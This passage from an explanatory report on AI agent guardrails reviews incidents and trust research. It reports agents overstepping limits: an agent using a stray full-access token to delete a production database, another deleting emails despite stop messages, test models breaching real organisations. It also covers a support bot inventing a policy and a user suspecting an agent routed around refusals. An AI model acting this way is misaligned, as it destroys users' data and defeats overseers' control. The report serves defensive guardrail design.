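| Is compaction needed? | No | Yes, repeatedly |

The test inbox is small enough that the instruction stays in the context window throughout, but each compaction in the main inbox can leave it out of the summary. Even an agent that forgot its instructions at every compaction would still have passed weeks of tests on the small inbox.

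Yue was unsure of the cause. When another user suggested that the agent had instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find beforehand but might have missed something. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying that she hadn't figured out that part yet. A leftover instruction and a lost one could also have caused the failure together.

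The extent of the damage is uncertain too. TechBriefly puts it at 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's entry under *Summer Yue* records only that the agent tried to delete emails. It is also unclear how many Yue recovered.

Whatever the cause, the requirement for approval existed only in text that the model was supposed to read. If the harness had held every deletion until Yue approved it, the agent would have had to wait even if it lost the instruction. A login that let the agent read and label emails but not delete them would also have prevented the deletions. In Claude Code, a deny rule would serve the same purpose.

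The stop messages had a similar weakness. A message can stop an agent only if the harness delivers it before the next tool call and the model then obeys it. The screenshots don't show which step failed. Ending the program that runs the agent doesn't depend on either step, but Yue couldn't do that from her phone. The Daily Star reported that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had previously acknowledged that the tool was unfinished.

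### PocketOS: a production database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, it had a coding agent at work in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder describes what happened next (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*):

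1. The agent ran into a mismatch between credentials.
2. It looked for another credential and found an API token, a key that lets software give orders to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The token was in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's team had created it to add and remove web domains.
3. The agent used the token to request the deletion of a volume, the storage that held the live database.
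4. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

The deletion took nine seconds, and nobody had asked for it. The agent's search for another token closely resembles the overeager behaviour recorded in Anthropic's incident log. Several limits could have stopped the deletion or made it harmless.

Crane says that both Cursor's system prompt and his own project files contained safety rules. The most specific rule he quotes forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asks for them. The agent deleted the volume through Railway's API instead. A person would understand that the rule was meant to prevent this too, but a check that looked only for git commands would have allowed it.

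Crane cites Cursor's advertised "Destructive Guardrails", which can stop commands that might harm a production system. He doesn't say whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask before it ran shell commands. An approval prompt might not have helped much, because the command identified the volume only by a code beginning with 3d2c42fb, and nothing in it showed that this was the production database.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers can limit a Railway token's access. Crane writes that every token has full power and that customers have wanted narrower ones for years. Railway published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, four days after the deletion. In it, Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to one workspace, or to one project and environment, but that the token in this incident had access to the whole account. He concedes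 that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

Each is partly right. A token limited to the staging environment would have protected the live data. But Crane wanted to limit what an agent could do, and project and workspace tokens limit only where it can act. Managing web domains doesn't require permission to delete a database. Of the four kinds of access that Abdelwahab lists, only the one for outside apps has finer permissions.

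**Delayed deletion.** When a customer deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the data stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but deletions through the API, which agents use, took effect at once. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's public help forum, an employee explains this difference to another customer, whose volume had disappeared on 13 April, and quotes the company's documentation.

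Railway stored the volume's backups with the volume, so both appeared to be lost. The most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday, his customers, the rental companies, had no record of the people who came to collect their cars. He spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

### What Railway recovered and what it changed

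More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered it. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Railway restored everything within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane. Crane's original post, which he didn't intend as a final account, therefore overstates the permanent loss, but it remains a good record of the disruption.

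According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane could not see or restore the copies at the other site, so they were of no use to him for two days. He blames Cursor and Railway, and had contacted lawyers when he wrote his post. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions on an old part of the API. Both men had a commercial interest in their version, but they agree on the token, the command and the missing delay.

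The agent's "confession" adds little to this. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Other explanations would also fit the facts, and the model produced this one only after Crane asked why it had acted. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes a similar point under the heading "Confessing without understanding".

Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, as its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May. It also delayed the deletion of backups. The change works whether the request comes from an overeager agent, an attacker, a faulty script or a tired employee, because nobody has to judge the intent behind it. Legitimate deletions still go through, but the data takes longer to disappear.

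The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion within 48 hours. PocketOS noticed within minutes because its customers depended on the database, but a company might not miss an archive for weeks. The delay also covers only the deletion of whole volumes. Replit's agent erased records inside a working database, and being able to recover a deleted volume wouldn't have restored them. The delay also doesn't stop anyone who finds a powerful token from copying the data.

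Abdelwahab also encourages customers to connect their agents through a new Railway server that offers a fixed set of tools, uses short-lived tokens, and lets the customer choose which projects the agent can reach. He claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That is too strong, because the server doesn't protect a customer whose agent can find a key and call the API directly, as PocketOS's agent did with an old key it found on the computer.

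In a forum thread (sungkhum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*), another customer reported adding a separate backup after reading Crane's post, and others asked for keys with narrower permissions. Crane kept using AI agents every day and told ABC News that he was "extremely bullish" on the technology, though he also said, "I thought we were protected."

### Cursor's support bot: an answer that nobody checked

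In the incidents described so far, a check on tool calls could have prevented the damage. A year before the PocketOS deletion, Cursor had a problem that such a check would have missed. In April 2025, Ars Technica reported in *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* that the editor had begun logging users out when they switched computers. When one user wrote to customer support, the AI agent, "Sam", replied that this was expected under a new policy allowing only one device per subscription.

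Sam was a bot, and the policy didn't exist. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said people could use several machines, and traced the logouts to a change meant to make sessions more secure. He apologised, and the company refunded the customer and began labelling AI replies in its support email.

The harm came entirely from the bot's reply, since it hadn't changed any account or called a forbidden tool. The reply therefore needed checking, either against Cursor's actual policies or by an employee. In the shop, an agent could likewise tell a customer that refunds require the original box. The customer would give up before anyone proposed a refund, so the refund check would never run.

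Labeling an answer as AI-generated helps customers judge how much to rely on it, though it doesn't make the answer correct. People who thought Sam was an employee had good reason to believe the policy was real.

Reports that customers cancelled have some basis. Ars Technica found several people on Reddit who said they had cancelled their subscriptions because of the supposed policy. These self-reports can't show how much business Cursor lost. Some of these customers may have changed their minds after Truell corrected the answer, and others may have left because of the logouts themselves.

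### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests: incomplete isolation

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured tests, which went back to April.

In this kind of test, the agent's task is to attack a system. A rule against attacks would defeat the test's purpose, and a model judge would have to work out from each command whether the target was part of the test. Safety therefore depends heavily on isolating the agent so that it can't reach anything outside the test. Here people assumed the agent was isolated, but the configuration allowed access beyond the test.

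The shop could make a smaller version of the same mistake. Suppose its owners test the refund agent with invented orders but leave the live payment key in the settings. The agent would behave as it would in a proper test, and the test report would look the same, but real money would leave the account. So the owners would have to test the boundary separately, for example by checking that a payment request from the test environment fails.

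### The mismatches side by side

An incident can appear in more than one row of this table, because several limits could have stopped the same action.

| Mismatch | Incident | What people relied on | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object checked | PocketOS | A rule against destructive git commands | A limit on deletion by any route |
| Wrong object checked | Cursor support | A bot's answer about company policy | A comparison with the real policy |
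| Rule not enforced | Replit | A freeze written in the conversation | Software that blocked changes |
| Rule not enforced | Yue's inbox | A request to wait for approval | A hold on every deletion |
| Access too broad | PocketOS | A token created to manage domains | A token that could do only that |
| Access too broad | Replit | A supposedly separate test database | Actual separation from live data |
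| Test unlike deployment | Yue's inbox | Weeks of success on a small inbox | A test long enough to trigger compaction |
| Test unlike deployment | Anthropic's tests | Isolation from real systems | A check that the isolation worked |
| No dependable recovery | PocketOS | Backups stored with the volume | A delay, and a separate copy the customer could restore |

We can't tell from the table how often each of these failures happens, because people tend to publish incidents with dramatic losses, and news outlets pick up striking stories, such as an AI safety researcher losing control of her own inbox. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. People are less likely to write about a guardrail that stopped an agent from deleting a database.

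The five reports also can't establish how common such incidents are, because there is no count of the comparable tasks agents worked on over this period. Five incidents would be one in 20,000 if there had been 100,000 tasks, but one in 20 million if there had been 100 million. The coding logs that Tang and colleagues studied are a better guide to frequency because they include the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

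Publicity also distorts the mix of causes. A company notices within minutes that its database is gone, but it may never discover that an agent read a private file or refunded the wrong order. So the number of rows for broad access doesn't show that it is a more common problem than unchecked answers. The cases also aren't a sound basis for ranking vendors. Cursor and Anthropic each appear twice, but a widely used product will have more incidents than an equally safe one that few people use. A company that discloses its own failures will also look worse than one that keeps quiet.

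## Do guardrail failures reduce users' trust?

Guardrail failures probably reduce users' trust, but the evidence is thin and mostly indirect. In the most relevant experiment, 20 students trusted an agent less when it sent an email without showing it to them first. Their trust returned to its earlier level on the next task, minutes later. Most of the other experiments used robots or chatbots, and none of them varied only the guardrail.

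### Trust and reliance

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust between people as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that person. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, apply the idea to machines such as autopilots. They define trust as the attitude that a human or automated agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They call the resulting use of the machine reliance.

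People can trust a system without relying on it, for example when they have no time to switch it on, and they can rely on a system they don't trust. Mayer and colleagues point out that people cooperate with someone they distrust if an outside control would punish any betrayal, because they risk very little. A guardrail can have the same effect. If the refund tool can't pay more than $50 without approval, the shop's owners can let the agent issue refunds even if they think poorly of its judgement.

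So someone who keeps using an agent may not trust it, and someone who stops may have left because of the price.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues name three qualities that make someone seem trustworthy. Ability is competence in a particular area, benevolence is goodwill towards the person placing the trust, and integrity is keeping to principles that person accepts. The three can vary separately, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust.

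Software has no goodwill or principles in the human sense, so Lee and See use machine counterparts: performance (what the system does), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers built it). Integrity corresponds to process, so a user can judge whether an agent keeps to its limits without believing that it has a character.

Suppose an employee of the shop asks the agent to draft a reply to an angry customer, and the agent writes a good reply but sends it without being asked. The reply is evidence that the agent writes well, but sending it suggests that the agent doesn't keep to the limits of a request. The employee may expect the next draft to be good too and still hesitate to ask for one.

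Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument in the AuthorizationBench paper. They draw on the law of agency, which requires a person acting for someone else to stay within the authority given. They write that exceeding this authority undermines trust even if no harm follows, and that the damage is "relational rather than material". But their benchmark measured what agents did, not how users reacted, so their claim about users' trust is a hypothesis.

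The staff member could also conclude that the agent had misunderstood the word "draft". That would be a failure of ability, and she might expect a clearer instruction to prevent it.

### When losing trust is a correction

A fall in trust can be good for the user. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse comes from too little trust, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of automation.

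If T is a user's trust and W is the agent's trustworthiness, both on the same scale, the error is

T − W

Suppose the shop's agent handles 95% of refunds correctly, the owner believes it handles 99%, and she then discovers a wrong refund.

| | Owner's belief (T) | Actual rate (W) | T − W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 99% | 95% | +4 points |
| After a measured reaction | 95% | 95% | 0 |
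| After an overreaction | 80% | 95% | −15 points |

In the last row, her belief has fallen by 19 points. The first 4 points corrected an overestimate, and the other 15 made her belief too low. A survey that records only the total fall doesn't show how much of it was a correction.

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that estimates both quantities during a conversation and steps in when the gap between them becomes too wide. The researchers ran 15 sessions on hiring, financial and legal tasks. The chatbot's policy was to answer overtrust with an explanation, but in the logs, corrections narrowed the gap in all six observed cases.

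These results can't show that anyone's trust became more accurate. Trustworthiness was estimated from an observer's judgement rather than from measured errors, and trust mostly from whether people accepted the chatbot's answers, which Lee and See would call reliance.

### The Virginia Tech study

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech to complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, the agent that Summer Yue had used on her inbox. The students used invented files and a test email account. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven questions, including how well it had succeeded, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

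| Task, in the order performed | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a course | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The demand for approval was significantly higher on the email task than on any other task, and trust was significantly lower than on three of the other four. This version of OpenClaw sent the email without a preview. All 20 students mentioned this in their comments, and 18 wrote that they had wanted to see the email first.

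Most of them also thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this combination "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent went ahead without permission. They inferred it from the comments and ratings because they did not ask about regret directly.

### What the email task can and can't establish

The scenario told the students to have the agent draft and send the email, so sending it was authorized under the definition used for unauthorized actions. One student admitted asking the agent to send it but still expected a guardrail to hold it for review. The students objected to a missing confirmation step, not to an agent ignoring a limit or a guardrail failing.

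The schedule task comes closer to an unauthorized action, because the agent saved a file nobody had asked for. Eight of the 20 students wrote that this surprised them, but average trust on that task was still 3.85. People may care less about whether they authorized an action than about whether it reaches someone else and can't be undone.

Pochampally and colleagues favour that explanation, but it rests on one task. The email differed from the other tasks in several ways: it was irreversible, visible to a professor and socially awkward if it went wrong. The researchers also classed the submission check as irreversible and high-stakes, yet it produced the lowest demand for approval. In that task, the agent only named the right file and left the student to submit it. The difference in demand for approval may simply reflect whether the agent acted or only gave advice.

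Accuracy is another possible cause. The email task had both the lowest success rating and the lowest trust. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 69 studies with 7,769 participants in which a robot's performance was the strongest predictor of trust. Some of the drop in trust to 3.10 could therefore reflect a weaker email. Accuracy is less able to explain the demand for approval, which rose far more than the success rating fell.

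The unanimous comments are also less striking because students were asked after each task for its most confusing or risky aspect, which invited a complaint even from satisfied students. Fifteen of the 20 had listed security and unintended actions as a worry before they began, so publicity about agents may have prepared them to notice such problems. Privacy probably mattered less because the documents weren't their own.

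The sample was small, each rating came from a single question, and everyone did the tasks in the same order. The email was the agent's first outward action, so the students may have reacted partly to the novelty. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge the order problem and call for a repeat with the tasks shuffled. They also expect stronger reactions with real accounts, which is plausible but wasn't tested in this study.

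The students' trust was 3.90 before the email, 3.10 for the email and 3.95 on the next task. If the email had damaged their trust in the agent as a whole, the third rating should have been lower. The ratings fit well with what Lee and See call functional specificity, where people trust a system's functions separately. The students seem to have learned that OpenClaw shouldn't send email unsupervised and to have kept trusting it with other work.

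### Practitioners who doubt their agents

Working software practitioners use agents even when they have doubts about them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of the 115 respondents, all of whom had experience with agents, had doubts about whether agents did what they claimed to be doing. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 40.2% sometimes let an agent run with little active monitoring. One interviewee trusted the tool but didn't take that trust as proof that it did what it claimed.

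The survey recruited only people who used agents, so it can't show how many had given up on them. It also can't separate the effect of guardrails from other causes of doubt. Privacy clearly mattered, since 61.7% of respondents would never give an agent access to sensitive data. At least one interviewee had become more careful after reading "horror stories" about agents.

Some interviewees had seen agents overstep. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. Another refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and kept working. He suspected that it had found a way around his refusals. It may have found a legitimate alternative, as agents are designed to do, but he couldn't tell. So a guardrail that works can leave a user suspicious if it doesn't show what the agent did after a refusal.

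Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between two kinds of refusal. "You may not read my password file" blocks one action, while "attempt nothing that needs my password" rules out the whole approach. If an agent persists after the second kind, they consider it a potentially severe violation of trust, but they didn't measure its effect.

Guardrails can also raise trust. In the survey, 55.1% were more likely to grant a permission when safeguards limited risky actions, and several interviewees relaxed when they worked in a sandbox or relied on their employer's protections. Relaxing is sensible if the sandbox holds, but if it has a gap, the user is watching less closely when attention matters. The people in Yan's experiment had this problem. They felt strongly in control while they let through much of what the agent wasn't asked to do.

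### Do users mind every overstep?

Yan's results suggest that users don't necessarily resent actions they didn't request. In the group that wrote standing rules, participants approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead when asked about them, and the other 15 ran automatically.

Some of those people may have clicked without thinking, and others may have welcomed the extra help. The same action can still be acceptable when the agent asks and irritating when it doesn't. In the Virginia Tech study, too, the students mainly wanted a preview. If users' reactions depend on consent, counts of unauthorized actions will overstate how many outcomes users dislike, and a benchmark's miss rate can't show how much trust users lose.

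### Repairing trust after a failure

Researchers have studied trust repair mostly with robots and chatbots. They usually stage a failure, have the machine apologise, deny, explain or promise to do better, and then measure trust again.

A machine's words do less to restore trust as its failures accumulate. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* describes experiments by Esterwood and Robert in which none of the four responses fully restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness after three violations. But the robots kept failing, so people may not have had time to regain trust between failures. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler attempts at repair.

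Studies disagree about what a robot should blame for its failures. *WSM-Aware HRI* reports experiments in which a robot that blamed itself regained more trust than one that denied the fault. In a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen, people responded best when the robot blamed outside circumstances and worst when it blamed a lack of integrity. The kind of failure may explain some of the disagreement. An apology for a mistake implies that the machine can learn, but if it admits to breaking its principles, people have a reason to expect it to do so again.

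Evidence of improvement seems to restore trust better than talk. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) reviews studies in which people trusted a system more than they had at the start once it showed it had improved. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured trust before and after a staged failure and an apology. Participants who were optimistic about robots dismissed a single error, while pessimists wanted to see the robot correct it. After as few as two errors, people became less willing to give the robot the job again.

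An apology can also raise users' trust in an agent that is no more trustworthy than before. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) cites research in which people rated a chatbot as more intelligent and likable if its apology took full blame and conveyed empathy. A language model can write such an apology without any change to the software around it. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent's confession did not change how the next deletion would be handled, but Railway's 48-hour delay did.

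Researchers controlled the failures in these experiments, which removes much of the influence of publicity. But the failures were mostly performance errors that no guardrail was supposed to prevent, so the experiments are better evidence on how trust recovers than on whether a missed check damages it.

### Refusals and needless questions

A guardrail can also reduce users' trust by blocking legitimate requests. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 participants play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined a request and made the players wait 30 seconds while it helped someone out of the building. The players couldn't see the rescue. Half of them got the message "I'm busy", and the other half got the reason for the wait.

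| Average trust, out of 10 | "I'm busy" | With the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| At the end of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation didn't reduce the initial drop in trust, but trust recovered almost completely in the group that received it. On a longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, scores fell almost as much with the explanation (5.8 points) as without it (6.4 points), from just above 70 in both groups. The evidence that the explanation helped therefore comes mainly from one repeated question.

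The robot had a good reason to refuse, but a guardrail often doesn't. If the shop's agent says it can't refund a kettle because sale items are excluded, but the kettle wasn't on sale, the explanation shows the customer that the rule is wrong. The game also required players to use the robot for some fires, so they couldn't show distrust by working without it.

Many users of coding agents turn off the prompts instead of the agent. They then rely on the agent more, so distrust of a guardrail can look like trust in the agent. Someone who switches off an annoying check may think no better of the agent than before.

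The effect on safety can be large. Let m be a guardrail's miss rate and d the share of users who disable it. If everyone's agent proposes forbidden actions equally often, the share that gets through is

d + (1 − d) × m

Suppose a strict guardrail misses 2% of forbidden actions, but 30% of users disable it out of annoyance. A milder one misses 10%, and 5% of users disable it.

- strict: 30% + 70% × 2% = 31.4%
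- milder: 5% + 95% × 10% = 14.5%

In this invented case, the guardrail with the higher miss rate lets through less than half as much. No experiment cited here measured how d changes with the false-block rate, so a company would have to find out from its own users.

### Why people keep delegating

Jer Crane and Jason Lemkin both kept using agents after losing their databases, Lemkin at least for a while, which suggests that the guardrail failures didn't destroy their trust. OpenClaw had more than 370,000 stars on GitHub by the time of the Virginia Tech study, but a star is only a bookmark, and the total doesn't show whether interest slowed after Yue's account of her inbox.

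None of the 20 students ruled out using OpenClaw either, although 18 considered it riskier than an ordinary chatbot. Nine would use it only for low-stakes personal tasks.

Users can lose much of their trust in an agent and still keep using it. Suppose an agent saves a developer $30 of work per task, and she believes there is a 1% chance that it will cause $500 of damage. The expected loss is $5, so she delegates. After a failure, she raises her estimate to 4%. The expected loss is now $20, which is still less than $30, so she keeps delegating even though she thinks the agent is four times as likely to cause damage. On a task where the damage could reach $1,000, the expected loss would be $40 and she would do the work herself.

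Users can also keep delegating because they have added protection, as one Railway customer did with a separate backup. Mayer and colleagues would describe this as cooperation with less vulnerability. The counter-evidence therefore rules out the claim that publicized failures generally drive users away, but it does not show whether users trust the agent less or give it safer work.

Departures are just as ambiguous, as the cancelled Cursor subscriptions showed.

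### Which steps have evidence?

The claim that mismatched guardrails erode trust contains several smaller claims, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails let through actions that users didn't allow | Shown | Benchmarks and documented incidents |
| Users notice | Shown for some cases | Complaints in coding logs, which omit whatever went unnoticed |
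| Users object even when the work is good | Shown in one small study | The email task at Virginia Tech |
| They trust the whole agent less | Inferred | Trust was back to normal on the students' next task |
| The guardrail is the cause, and not accuracy, privacy or publicity | Inferred | No study changed the guardrail alone |
| They then delegate less | Inferred for software agents | Robot experiments, with mixed signs from incidents |

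An experiment could test the last three steps together. Researchers would give every participant the same agent, limit and finished email. For one group, the guardrail would hold the email for approval, and for the other it would fail and let the email be sent without approval. Both groups would rate their trust before and after, and then choose which of several further tasks to hand over to the agent.

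Such a study needn't be huge. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs 16 × (standard deviation / difference)² people. Trust ratings on the Virginia Tech email task had a standard deviation of 0.91, so detecting a half-point difference would take about 53 people per group.

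## How can guardrails be matched to the risks an agent meets?

A team can match guardrails to risks by going through everything its agent is able to do and protecting each action according to the damage it could cause. The work has five steps:

1. List every action that the agent's tools and credentials allow, including those nobody expects it to take.
2. Rate each action by the size of the possible loss, whether anyone can reverse it, whether outsiders see it, and how much untrusted content the agent reads first.
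3. Choose the cheapest protection that brings the risk down to an acceptable level.
4. Test whether the protection stops forbidden actions and lets acceptable ones through.
5. Revise the list, the ratings and the protections after incidents and near misses.

The list of risks has to start from what the agent can do, which may be much more than its job requires. PocketOS had created a token for managing web domains, and its agent used it to delete the production database, an action that a list of the agent's intended tasks would have left out.

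### Four ratings for each action

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates factors that make an agent's failure worse from factors that make it more likely. Those that make it worse include the size of the loss and whether it can be reversed. Exposure to untrusted content makes failure more likely, because an attacker can plant instructions on the open web more easily than in a knowledge base that trusted staff maintain.

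One reason to rate visibility to outsiders separately, which IMDA doesn't do, is that a company can't take back what a customer has read. Another is that people seem to care about it, as the Virginia Tech students' reactions to the email sent without a preview suggested.

Suppose the shop's owners are also considering a fifth tool, which deletes a customer's account on request. Their ratings might look like this:

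| Action | Possible loss | Reversible? | Seen by outsiders? | Untrusted content read first | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Another customer's address and purchases | No, once someone has read them | Only if the agent repeats them | The customer's message | Code returns only the verified customer's orders |
| Refund of $50 or less | $50, or $200 a day per customer | Rarely | Yes | Message and order notes | Identity rule, ownership rule and daily cap; staff audit a sample |
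| Refund above $50 | Up to $200 | Rarely | Yes | Message and order notes | The same rules, plus staff approval with the order on screen |
| Email | From a confusing reply to a leaked customer record | No | Yes | Message and order notes | Code sets the recipient; a model judge reads the text |
| Account deletion | The customer's whole history | Only with a recoverable copy | Yes | The customer's message | The agent files a request, staff delete the account, and the data stays recoverable for 30 days |

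The two kinds of refund differ only in the size of the loss, so the larger refund gets one extra protection. Account deletion gets the strictest treatment partly because it is rare. If the shop receives three deletion requests a month, staff can handle them in a few minutes, and the owners gain almost nothing by letting the agent delete accounts.

Looking up an order can be risky even though it changes nothing, because an order note may contain planted instructions, and the agent reads it just before it issues refunds and writes emails. An action's risk rating therefore has to include what its result may lead the agent to do next.

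IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, used a similar method when it replaced its own IT help desk software with an agent. The company scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it.

- About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go to the agent alone. A reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
- For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent finds the likely cause and an engineer approves the fix.
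- The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

Dayos's question about review is worth adding to any rating, because an approval step achieves little if the reviewer can't tell a good request from a bad one. The company reports saving $121,000 a year in licence costs, but the case study gives no error rates, so it illustrates the method without showing how well it works.

### Choosing the cheapest sufficient protection

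A protection costs money in three ways: it misses some forbidden actions, it blocks some acceptable ones, and someone has to run it. The total is

F × m × L + A × f × b + c

where F and A are the numbers of forbidden and acceptable actions, m is the miss rate, L is the loss from each miss, f is the false-block rate, b is the cost of each false block, and c is the running cost.

Suppose the shop's agent writes 2,000 emails a month, and 10 of them would reveal something confidential, each causing an average loss of $300. Each false block costs $2 of staff time. The owners compare four options, with error rates invented for this example.

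| Protection | Confidential emails sent | Acceptable emails blocked | Running cost | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Code allows only the customer's own address | 4 | 20 | $0 | $1,240 |
| The same rule, then a model judge | 1 | 60 | $20 | $440 |
| Staff read every email | 5 | 0 | $2,000 | $3,500 |

In this example, having staff read all 2,000 emails costs more than having no protection, because their time is expensive and tired readers miss half the problems. The rule and the judge work well together because they catch different mistakes. The rule stops emails to strangers, and the judge looks for confidential text in emails to the right person.

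A rare disaster can be hard to see in an average. If one email could send the entire customer list to a stranger, the owners should first rule out every option that leaves this possible, for example by removing the agent's ability to attach files or export records. Comparing monthly totals makes sense only after that.

IMDA similarly recommends limits that software enforces over instructions in a prompt, especially for risky actions. It suggests adding monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable, and reserves model-based checks for risks that are hard to define with fixed rules, such as harmful content.

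The ratings should also determine how long an approval lasts. In IMDA's account of CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, approval to edit files expires at the end of the session, while approval to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or command. The riskier action can therefore get the longer approval, since a shell command can usually do more damage than an edit. CodeBuddy partly compensates by asking again when a previously approved command looks suspicious.

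### Matched controls

To test a guardrail, a developer needs situations in which the agent should not act, often called traps. Each trap should have a matched control, a second task that differs only in the detail that makes it right to act. In the shop, a customer might ask for a $30 refund on an order that belongs to someone else. The control uses the same words, item and amount, but the order is the customer's own.

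A guardrail that blocks every refund passes all the traps and fails all the controls, while one that allows every refund does the reverse. Only a guardrail that responds to ownership passes both. The Caper experiments used safe twins to make the same kind of distinction.

The pair of tests can't show whether a guardrail checks ownership if the orders also differ in a second detail. If the stranger's order is for $300 and the customer's own is for $30, a guardrail that checks only the amount would pass both tests without checking who owns the order.

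Testers can apply the same idea to data access. IMDA describes how the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company. The testers used seven accounts with different access rights across four business areas. From an account limited to property data, they asked increasingly indirect questions about data from other areas, such as a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. Comparing the answers with those given to authorised accounts helped them recognise partial leaks.

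### Wajo's test of its own assistant

*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) provides the most detailed comparison, using matched controls, of an agent with and without its guardrails. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues tested Fo, a personal assistant made by their employer, Wajo. They built a simulated world of shops, clinics, landlords and friends, each with an inbox, a website or a phone line. A language model played the user and answered the assistant's questions.

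In one kind of trap, the user's wording suggests sending a message but doesn't authorise it, as when he asks the assistant to "see what Dana thinks" about a draft he hasn't approved. The assistant should ask first, and when it does, the user refuses. In the matched control, he agrees and the assistant has to send the message. In another kind of trap, the assistant knows a private detail, such as a relative's diagnosis, and could reveal it on a thread that other people read. In the control, the assistant is asked to share the same detail with someone who needs it.

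The researchers ran each of the 60 traps, 147 controls and 104 ordinary errands three times. They compared Fo with the same harness without guardrails, and with three base models that had the same tools but only a short instruction to act for the user.

| | Three base models | Fo's harness, guardrails off | Fo, guardrails on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap runs with a violation | 25% to 41% | 20 of 173 (12%) | 10 of 172 (6%) |
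| Control runs in which the permitted action went ahead | 94% to 95% | 400 of 429 (93%) | 394 of 432 (91%) |
| Errands completed | 50% to 64% | 70% | 71% |
| User's replies per trap run | 0.23 to 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The guardrails halved the number of violations, but the difference could be due to chance. The estimated improvement is 6.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 13.9. Confirming a fall from 12% to 6% would take roughly 380 independent runs of each version, by the same rule of thumb used to set the group size for a trust experiment. Wajo had about 170 runs of each, and these were repeats of only 60 tasks.

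The researchers also read every violation the graders had flagged. They counted five clear harms without the guardrails and none with them, and judged most of the other violations debatable. This result is encouraging, but the counts are small and the company's own researchers decided which harms were clear.

Most of Fo's advantage over the base models came from parts of the harness other than the guardrails, mainly its instructions and built-in know-how, since the tools were the same. With the guardrails off, Fo's violation rate was already 14 to 29 percentage points lower than the base models' rates. Fo runs on only one of those three models, so the other two comparisons also reflect a difference in model.

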